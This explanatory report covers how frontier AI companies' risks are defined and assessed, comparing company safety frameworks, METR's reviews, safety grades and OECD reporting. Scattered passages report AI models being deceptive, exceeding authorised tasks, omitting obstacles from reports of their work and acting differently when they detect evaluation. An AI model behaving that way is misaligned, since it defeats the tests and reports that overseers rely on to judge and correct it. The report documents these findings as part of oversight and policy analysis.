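# Global risks from major technology companies' AI activities and how international bodies assess them

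## What counts as a global risk from corporate AI, and who assesses it

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and businesses and governments build the same models into their own services. A flaw or a bad decision at one company can therefore cause harm in countries where it has no office and answers to no regulator.

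Governments jointly took up the problem in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they started an international scientific assessment. Since then, the United Nations has set up its own scientific panel, and the European Union (EU) has passed a binding law. Financial authorities examine what AI could do to banks and markets.

### Models, agents and the companies behind them

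A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, describes how a company makes one. The company first trains a neural network on a very large collection of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. The company then trains the model further on narrower material and on human feedback, adds filters and an interface, and offers the result to users. In 2025, for example, OpenAI built its product ChatGPT around its model GPT-5. The company that develops a model and places it on the market is called its provider.

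A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the label passes to newer models as the technology improves. An AI agent is a system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with little human involvement. Developers make one by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The agent takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. It may delete a file or send a payment by mistake before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake causes such damage only if someone acts on it.

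Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Private firms therefore make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and access, and those decisions have effects abroad. What a company puts into training largely determines which languages a model handles well, and how safely. The United Nations Panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards that a provider designed for other markets may also miss fraud on a mobile-money service in East Africa.

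Releasing a model spreads its effects further. A few models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one of them can appear in all those sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a single point of failure and note that switching to a rival may not help much, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. A provider that sells access over the internet can correct or withdraw the model, but once a provider has published the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved.

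Withholding a model can also affect people in other countries. A hospital or ministry that relies on a foreign provider can lose access, and while it has access it has little say over the standards and safeguards. A company can still use a model internally while withholding it from sale. Leading companies run internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer to the public, and outsiders know little about them.

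### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

In the broadest sense, a systemic risk is one whose harm can spread through a whole market, financial system or society. Each body that assesses AI companies defines the term more narrowly.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act makes general-purpose models "with systemic risk" a legal category, and their providers have extra duties. The *International AI Safety Report* uses systemic risk as one of three headings, alongside malicious use, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, and malfunction, where the AI fails or escapes control. The term has an older meaning in finance, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, set out for the G20 governments after the financial crisis in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance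 of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009).

| Source of the definition | Where the risk comes from | What makes it systemic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | A significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale along the value chain |
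| Bengio and colleagues | Widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI | Harm that arises across society and the economy, such as disruption to jobs or loss of human autonomy |
| IMF, BIS and FSB | An impairment of all or part of the financial system | A disruption of financial services that could seriously hurt the real economy |

The EU definition changes as AI advances, because Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act ties "high-impact capabilities" to what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, ten times the threshold, according to Inside Privacy, a law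 firm's blog. Training operations have become a less reliable guide to capability because providers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer each time it answers, which doesn't add to the training total.

Financial authorities have no comparable number. The 2009 guidance tells them to consider an institution's size, whether others could supply the same services if it failed, and the links through which its distress would spread to the rest of the system. IMF, BIS and FSB staff stressed that systemic importance is a matter of degree and changes with the economic climate. A firm whose failure would have little effect in a good year might cause a general loss of confidence in a bad one. EU law uses the term "systemic risk" in more than one sense, including a financial one. The BCL's *Main concepts*, a page from Luxembourg's central bank, gives the definition from the rules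 that created the European Systemic Risk Board, which concern disruption in the financial system and do not mention AI.

Job losses show how much the definitions can differ. If companies in several countries replaced large numbers of junior office workers with AI, Bengio and colleagues would class this as a systemic risk. It is one of the two risks they examine under that heading, even though the national studies they reviewed had found no effect on overall employment. A financial authority would not consider the layoffs alone systemic. Under the 2009 guidance, even a fall in asset prices that severely damages the economy does not count unless it disrupts some financial service. The layoffs would become systemic if, for example, so many borrowers defaulted that banks cut back their lending.

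The answer is less certain under the AI Act. The definition does not name employment, although "society as a whole" is broad enough to include it. The risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and this condition is harder to meet because an older, cheaper model may be good enough for much routine office work.

Most of these answers would be the opposite for an attack on a payment system carried out with the help of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* would classify it as malicious use, while a financial authority would call it systemic once the interruption threatened the wider economy. It would probably also meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

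### The company practices that draw attention

Much of the concern is about the release of models. In 2025 several providers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. Some companies have also restricted models that passed a danger threshold, but the companies set that threshold themselves, and the United Nations Panel found no standard way to measure it and no outside verification.

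If a company's security is weak, someone can steal the weights of a restricted model, remove its safeguards, and use it anywhere. For this reason, the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commits its signatories to protect a model with strong digital and physical security until they publish or retire it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

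Testing an AI agent can itself do damage. An agent needs tools to show what it can do, and if the company tests it on a live network, it can reach other people's computers. The United Nations Panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating.

Other harm comes from ordinary products doing what users ask. The Panel reported that sexual deepfakes (fabricated images or video of real people) and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse now circulate more often, with women and children the main victims. Providers have some control over this, since research cited by Bengio and colleagues indicates that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring any ability to produce child abuse material.

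Market concentration and borrowing can do harm even if every AI model works as intended. At several steps in the AI supply chain, a single company produces most of the world's output, so it has power over prices and a disruption there could affect everyone else. Debt-funded expansion matters to financial authorities because the banks, bondholders and funds that finance a technology company's data centres share the loss if the expected revenue doesn't arrive. The 2009 guidance lists leverage, meaning reliance on borrowed money, among the signs of a vulnerable financial institution, so an authority assessing the AI boom needs to know how much the lenders themselves have borrowed.

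Companies have limited reason to correct these practices on their own. Much of the harm falls on people outside the company, and a provider that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure. They also acknowledge that some secrecy protects trade secrets and the security of the models, and that international rules limit national sovereignty, leave less room to experiment with different kinds of regulation, and can take years to negotiate.

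### The steps of a risk assessment

Most risk-management standards cover the same steps, though they use different terms and sometimes a different order. For example, a provider might want to know whether its new model would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

1. The provider identifies the risk. Its staff and outside specialists work out who might misuse the model, for what purpose and by what route, an exercise known as threat modelling.
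2. Evaluators analyse the risk. They put fixed sets of questions to the model (benchmarks), try to trick it into giving dangerous help (red-teaming), and may compare how novices perform with and without it. From the results they estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
3. The provider compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework or law requires extra safeguards. Companies usually set their thresholds in a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A careful provider leaves a margin, since tests can miss abilities that users later discover.
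4. If the model reaches the threshold, the provider reduces the risk. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, vet users or release it to a small group first. Then it tests again.
5. Somebody with authority decides on risk acceptance, that is, whether the risk left after the safeguards is low enough to proceed.
6. Outsiders verify the work. External evaluation means that people who do not work for the provider test the model themselves.
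7. The provider reports what it found and did. After release, EU law also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which are events that cause grave harm or have a link to it.

After release, a new use, a serious incident or an unexpected ability can invalidate the earlier judgement, and the provider then has to start the assessment again.

Risk analysis is technically fragile. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, and a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access. The weakness in risk acceptance is institutional. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance decision before release. Medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment, but the United Nations Panel judges that assurance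 for AI depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

What counts as a risk also depends on the baseline. Some companies consider only marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This avoids blaming a provider for information that anyone can find in a library, but it also means one company's incautious release can raise the baseline and make the next company's model look acceptable.

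### Who assesses, and with what power

Self-governance means that a company manages risk by rules it writes, applies and can change itself. Public oversight means that a body answerable to governments or the public examines the company, with or without legal powers. Due diligence falls between the two and is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm linked to its business. The company does this work itself, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, publishes guidance on it.

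| Body | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations Scientific Panel | Publish only | Covers non-military AI and sets no rules |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Publish only | Makes no policy recommendations |
| OECD | Request information | Companies report voluntarily |
| Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Request information and access to models | The provider can usually decline |
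| IMF and FSB | Request information from national authorities | No direct authority over AI companies |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Compel and fine | Covers models on the EU market |
| National financial supervisors | Compel and fine | Reach mainly banks and other financial firms |

The two scientific bodies lack enforcement powers by design. The Panel does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum of governments that receives the Panel's findings, has no enforcement role either. The Commission, by contrast, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to a model and ordering a recall.

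Governments can have legal power over AI companies and still lack good evidence about their models. The United Nations Panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. An authority that can demand documents still needs staff who know which ones to demand, and most governments, including those of many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The Panel also cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that are not engaged in the major talks on AI governance.

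## The safety commitments companies made in Seoul and the frameworks they wrote

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 AI companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of written promises about dangerous models, at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More companies joined before February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

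Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set the thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model passed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. Managing risk in this way is one of three outcomes listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. The other two are accountability and openness towards outsiders, including governments.

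The companies could choose their own thresholds. The governments assigned nobody to check them and set no penalty for a company that published nothing. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted 12 published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 came from signatories, so eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

### From a capability threshold to a release decision

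Under a safety framework, a model that reaches a threshold must have certain safeguards before the company proceeds. Anthropic wrote one of the first frameworks in September 2023, and its threshold for chemical and biological weapons has since gone through every stage of this process.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for such weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number a few hundred.

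Testing has not shown clearly whether models have reached the lower threshold. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most of the biology tests its staff can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but a good score doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

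Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic applied its safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels", as a precaution in May 2025. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from the classifiers, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and has tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

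Anthropic's own experts draft an assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk.

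A company can apply the right safeguard and still fail to keep it working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a weapons classifier that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on ai.rud.is. Two months later, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for finding holes in its biological weapons classifiers. It ran its own comparison between the system and the outsiders it pays to do the same work, and judged that it had met its self-imposed goal nearly three months early.

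### Three frameworks side by side

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of when Anthropic published its first. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as revised in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as revised in September 2025. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

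| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
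| Outside review | Compulsory if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits important evidence, or if the trust asks for it | When OpenAI judges that a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available | At the company's discretion |
| When it would stop | Promises delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Halts development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Holds back a release until an internal body accepts the safety case |

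Anthropic's list leaves out cyberattacks because the company does not consider them catastrophic enough by themselves. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, found the omission odd.

Even when two companies watch for the same danger, they can set very different thresholds. Anthropic counts research as dangerously automated if AI doubles the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether AI can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. If AI doubled a company's pace of progress, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's.

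Anthropic's commitment to stop development is much weaker than it once was. The company now promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are at a similar stage and one of them is careless. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

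### What the revisions changed

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy matched each level of capability to the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and that the company committed to pausing if it could not meet them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

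Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and the strictest measures are now among the recommendations. The company gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one had not persuaded others to act. Governments, particularly the US government, had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. And no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

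These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, including if rivals made no similar commitments, but that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not. In a discussion of the post on LessWrong, one critic replied that Anthropic could have made a conditional promise in the first place, and that turning an unconditional promise into a conditional one was a massive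 change. Nobody outside Anthropic could hold the company to the earlier text.

Smaller revisions went in both directions:

- In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below.
- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that weapons makers were more likely to trick a model than to steal it. The change came in the same month as the company's first use of ASL-3.
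- In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
- In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its research threshold. AI assistance that merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace of progress steady, no longer counts. The company also began to require public notice of every redaction in its risk reports, but it stopped promising the full text to all regular staff and now promises it to at least 200 people.

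Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks because the company preferred to address it through usage rules. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Commitments to pause have generally weakened. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*,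 2026).

### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies still sometimes cancel a release over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

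The decision is good evidence that an internal safety team can stop a commercial product. It's weaker evidence that the frameworks work, since none of the three dangers tracked in OpenAI's 2025 framework covers deception itself. OpenAI seems to have applied a broader standard than the one published in that framework, and outsiders can't tell how far short of it the model fell or whether the next model would meet a similar objection.

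OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. According to OpenAI's own safety documentation, the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, which makes its good results less reliable.

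### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The second case tested whether a company would report that it had crossed its own threshold. Anthropic set a threshold for automated research because AI that speeds up AI development could bring on every other danger before anyone has prepared for it. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

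Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the usual rate, and that AI itself is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple the computing power they use and their methods become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the effort doesn't always bring twice the progress.

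Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months in which it has to judge whether it has crossed such thresholds. In a May review of the first report, published in February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its findings. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

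The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. By then, Claude, the company's family of models, was writing a large majority of the code for its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests. It said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet doubling its pace.

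Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's calculation that one of the leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the figure was well below the threshold.

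METR knew about the difference because Anthropic had given it access. It worked with the company several times that autumn, each time on terms Anthropic agreed to. METR (2026) examined the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The largest piece of work was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

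| METR's work | What it saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review; redacted nothing |
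| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the November assessment, METR placed evaluators inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, and Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

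METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The public part of the evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

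These figures alone are not enough to say with confidence that Anthropic had passed a threshold set at two. METR's confidence came partly from material it could not publish. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also withheld the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

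METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the dramatic-acceleration threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

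Anthropic changed its position within a week. In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. An earlier amendment had said only that it might do so imminently. On 9 November, the company had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, because the safety documentation is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

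The difference could determine whether outside review is compulsory. A risk report must be reviewed externally when it covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the threshold and the public version omits important evidence. If the company maintains that no existing model has crossed the threshold, it could argue that the duty does not yet apply. Its plans for this stage also include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. They include a pause only if one of the two situations involving competitors arises.

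### How outside graders score the companies

METR looks at one company in depth, while the Future of Life Institute compares nine. None of the nine did well in the July 2026 edition of the institute's comparison. The institute uses 37 indicators in six areas and also sends the companies a survey. Reviewers grade the companies on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
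|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen and only Meta has risen. Mistral and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments but failed overall, so signing them is a poor predictor of a company's later conduct. The institute observes that Mistral's last place is awkward for Europe, which has the strictest AI law.

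The best marks are for sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a B-. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. The leading companies are much better at describing their precautions than at showing that these would be enough for the systems they hope to build.

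An index of this kind combines technical testing with governance and transparency, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A company can improve its grade by publishing a better document. Graders also could not have known about the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier until the company disclosed it.

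### The case for self-governance and the case against

One argument for letting companies write their own rules is that they can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, several to fix definitions that had failed in practice, and few legislatures could have kept up. Companies also employ many of the people who understand these models best, and only they can see the most capable models before release. METR got eleven weeks of access to internal data because Anthropic chose to give it.

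Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and its rivals copy it, partly because they want to hire the same people. Anthropic tells its recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice decided their choice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his account to some extent, as does their influence on legislation in California and New York and on the EU Code of Practice, which now requires signatories to write a framework.

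But Amodei does not think setting an example is enough. In the same essay he calls for legislation on risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and the overall pace of frontier development. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, but this too is voluntary, and it could stop.

The strongest evidence against self-governance is Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 rewrite of its framework. The company with the highest safety grade concluded that it could not keep an unconditional promise to pause while its competitors carried on. If that reasoning is correct, it applies even more to companies that care less about safety, and voluntary rules will be weakest when the danger is greatest, because that is also when a company has the most to lose by stopping.

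Companies have also faced few consequences for breaking safety promises. At Bletchley in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's testers examine models before release, but three had reportedly not done so by the following April, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Eight Seoul signatories missed their deadline without penalty. Anthropic made its November disclosure in a securities filing, where companies have a legal duty not to mislead investors. No comparable duty covers most of what they tell the public about safety. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

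Companies could in theory solve the problem of competition by agreeing to slow down together, but that may be illegal. On 18 September 2026 subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that when the companies' leaders publicly supported slower development, this amounted to an agreement among competitors that violated antitrust law. Paying customers benefit when chatbots improve quickly, so to them a joint pause looks much like a cartel restricting output.

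The court has not had to decide whether a public statement can amount to an agreement, but the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say to one another. This is particularly difficult for Anthropic, because its remaining promises to delay depend on knowing how safe its competitors' models are. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

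## Company reports and due diligence under the OECD

Since February 2025, the OECD has run an exercise in which companies publicly answer the same questions, so they can learn about each other's safety practices without holding private talks. The OECD also publishes guidance on due diligence, and the governments that follow its rules for multinational companies hear complaints from people who say a company has harmed them.

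### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, its digital ministers adopted a package that includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the code has 11 actions for companies. These include looking for risks and reducing them, reporting publicly on their systems, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

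The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD turned the 11 actions into a questionnaire of 39 mostly open questions in seven sections, and it publishes each company's answers in full. On 28 May 2026 it launched a second version, which it describes as simpler for small firms (OECD, 2026). Many open questions became checklists, and new questions cover AI agents. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also asks companies how they decide that a severe risk would be "unreasonable" if they did not reduce it.

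The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to 30 November. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported in both years. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, supplied ten of that year's reports, more than any other country.

Several leading developers are missing. Neither Meta nor xAI filed a report in either year. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged in May to complete the new version, but neither had filed a 2026 report by the end of November. By then, Amazon's only report was 13 months old, although companies are supposed to report every 12 months. Companies based in China cannot take part, because participation is limited to companies based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's AI principles.

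The OECD checks company reports only lightly. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the safeguards adequate. The company attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can ask for supporting material, which it does not publish. It can also remove a company from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to what the company reported, but someone else would normally have to discover the problem first.

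### Two answers to the same question

Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first reports on 15 April 2025. The first question was how each company defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks".

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most questions with a single sentence referring readers to a section of the company's website. It does state directly that all staff learn about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

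OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) summarises the company's safety framework. Under this framework, a "High" capability score delays a model's release until safeguards are sufficient, and a "Critical" score also delays further development. The company sorts risks into those it accepts, those it must reduce, and those that require it to redesign the system, escalate the matter or avoid the risk. It lists eight areas of concern, including help with biological attacks, weak human oversight, and unclear responsibility when another company builds on its model.

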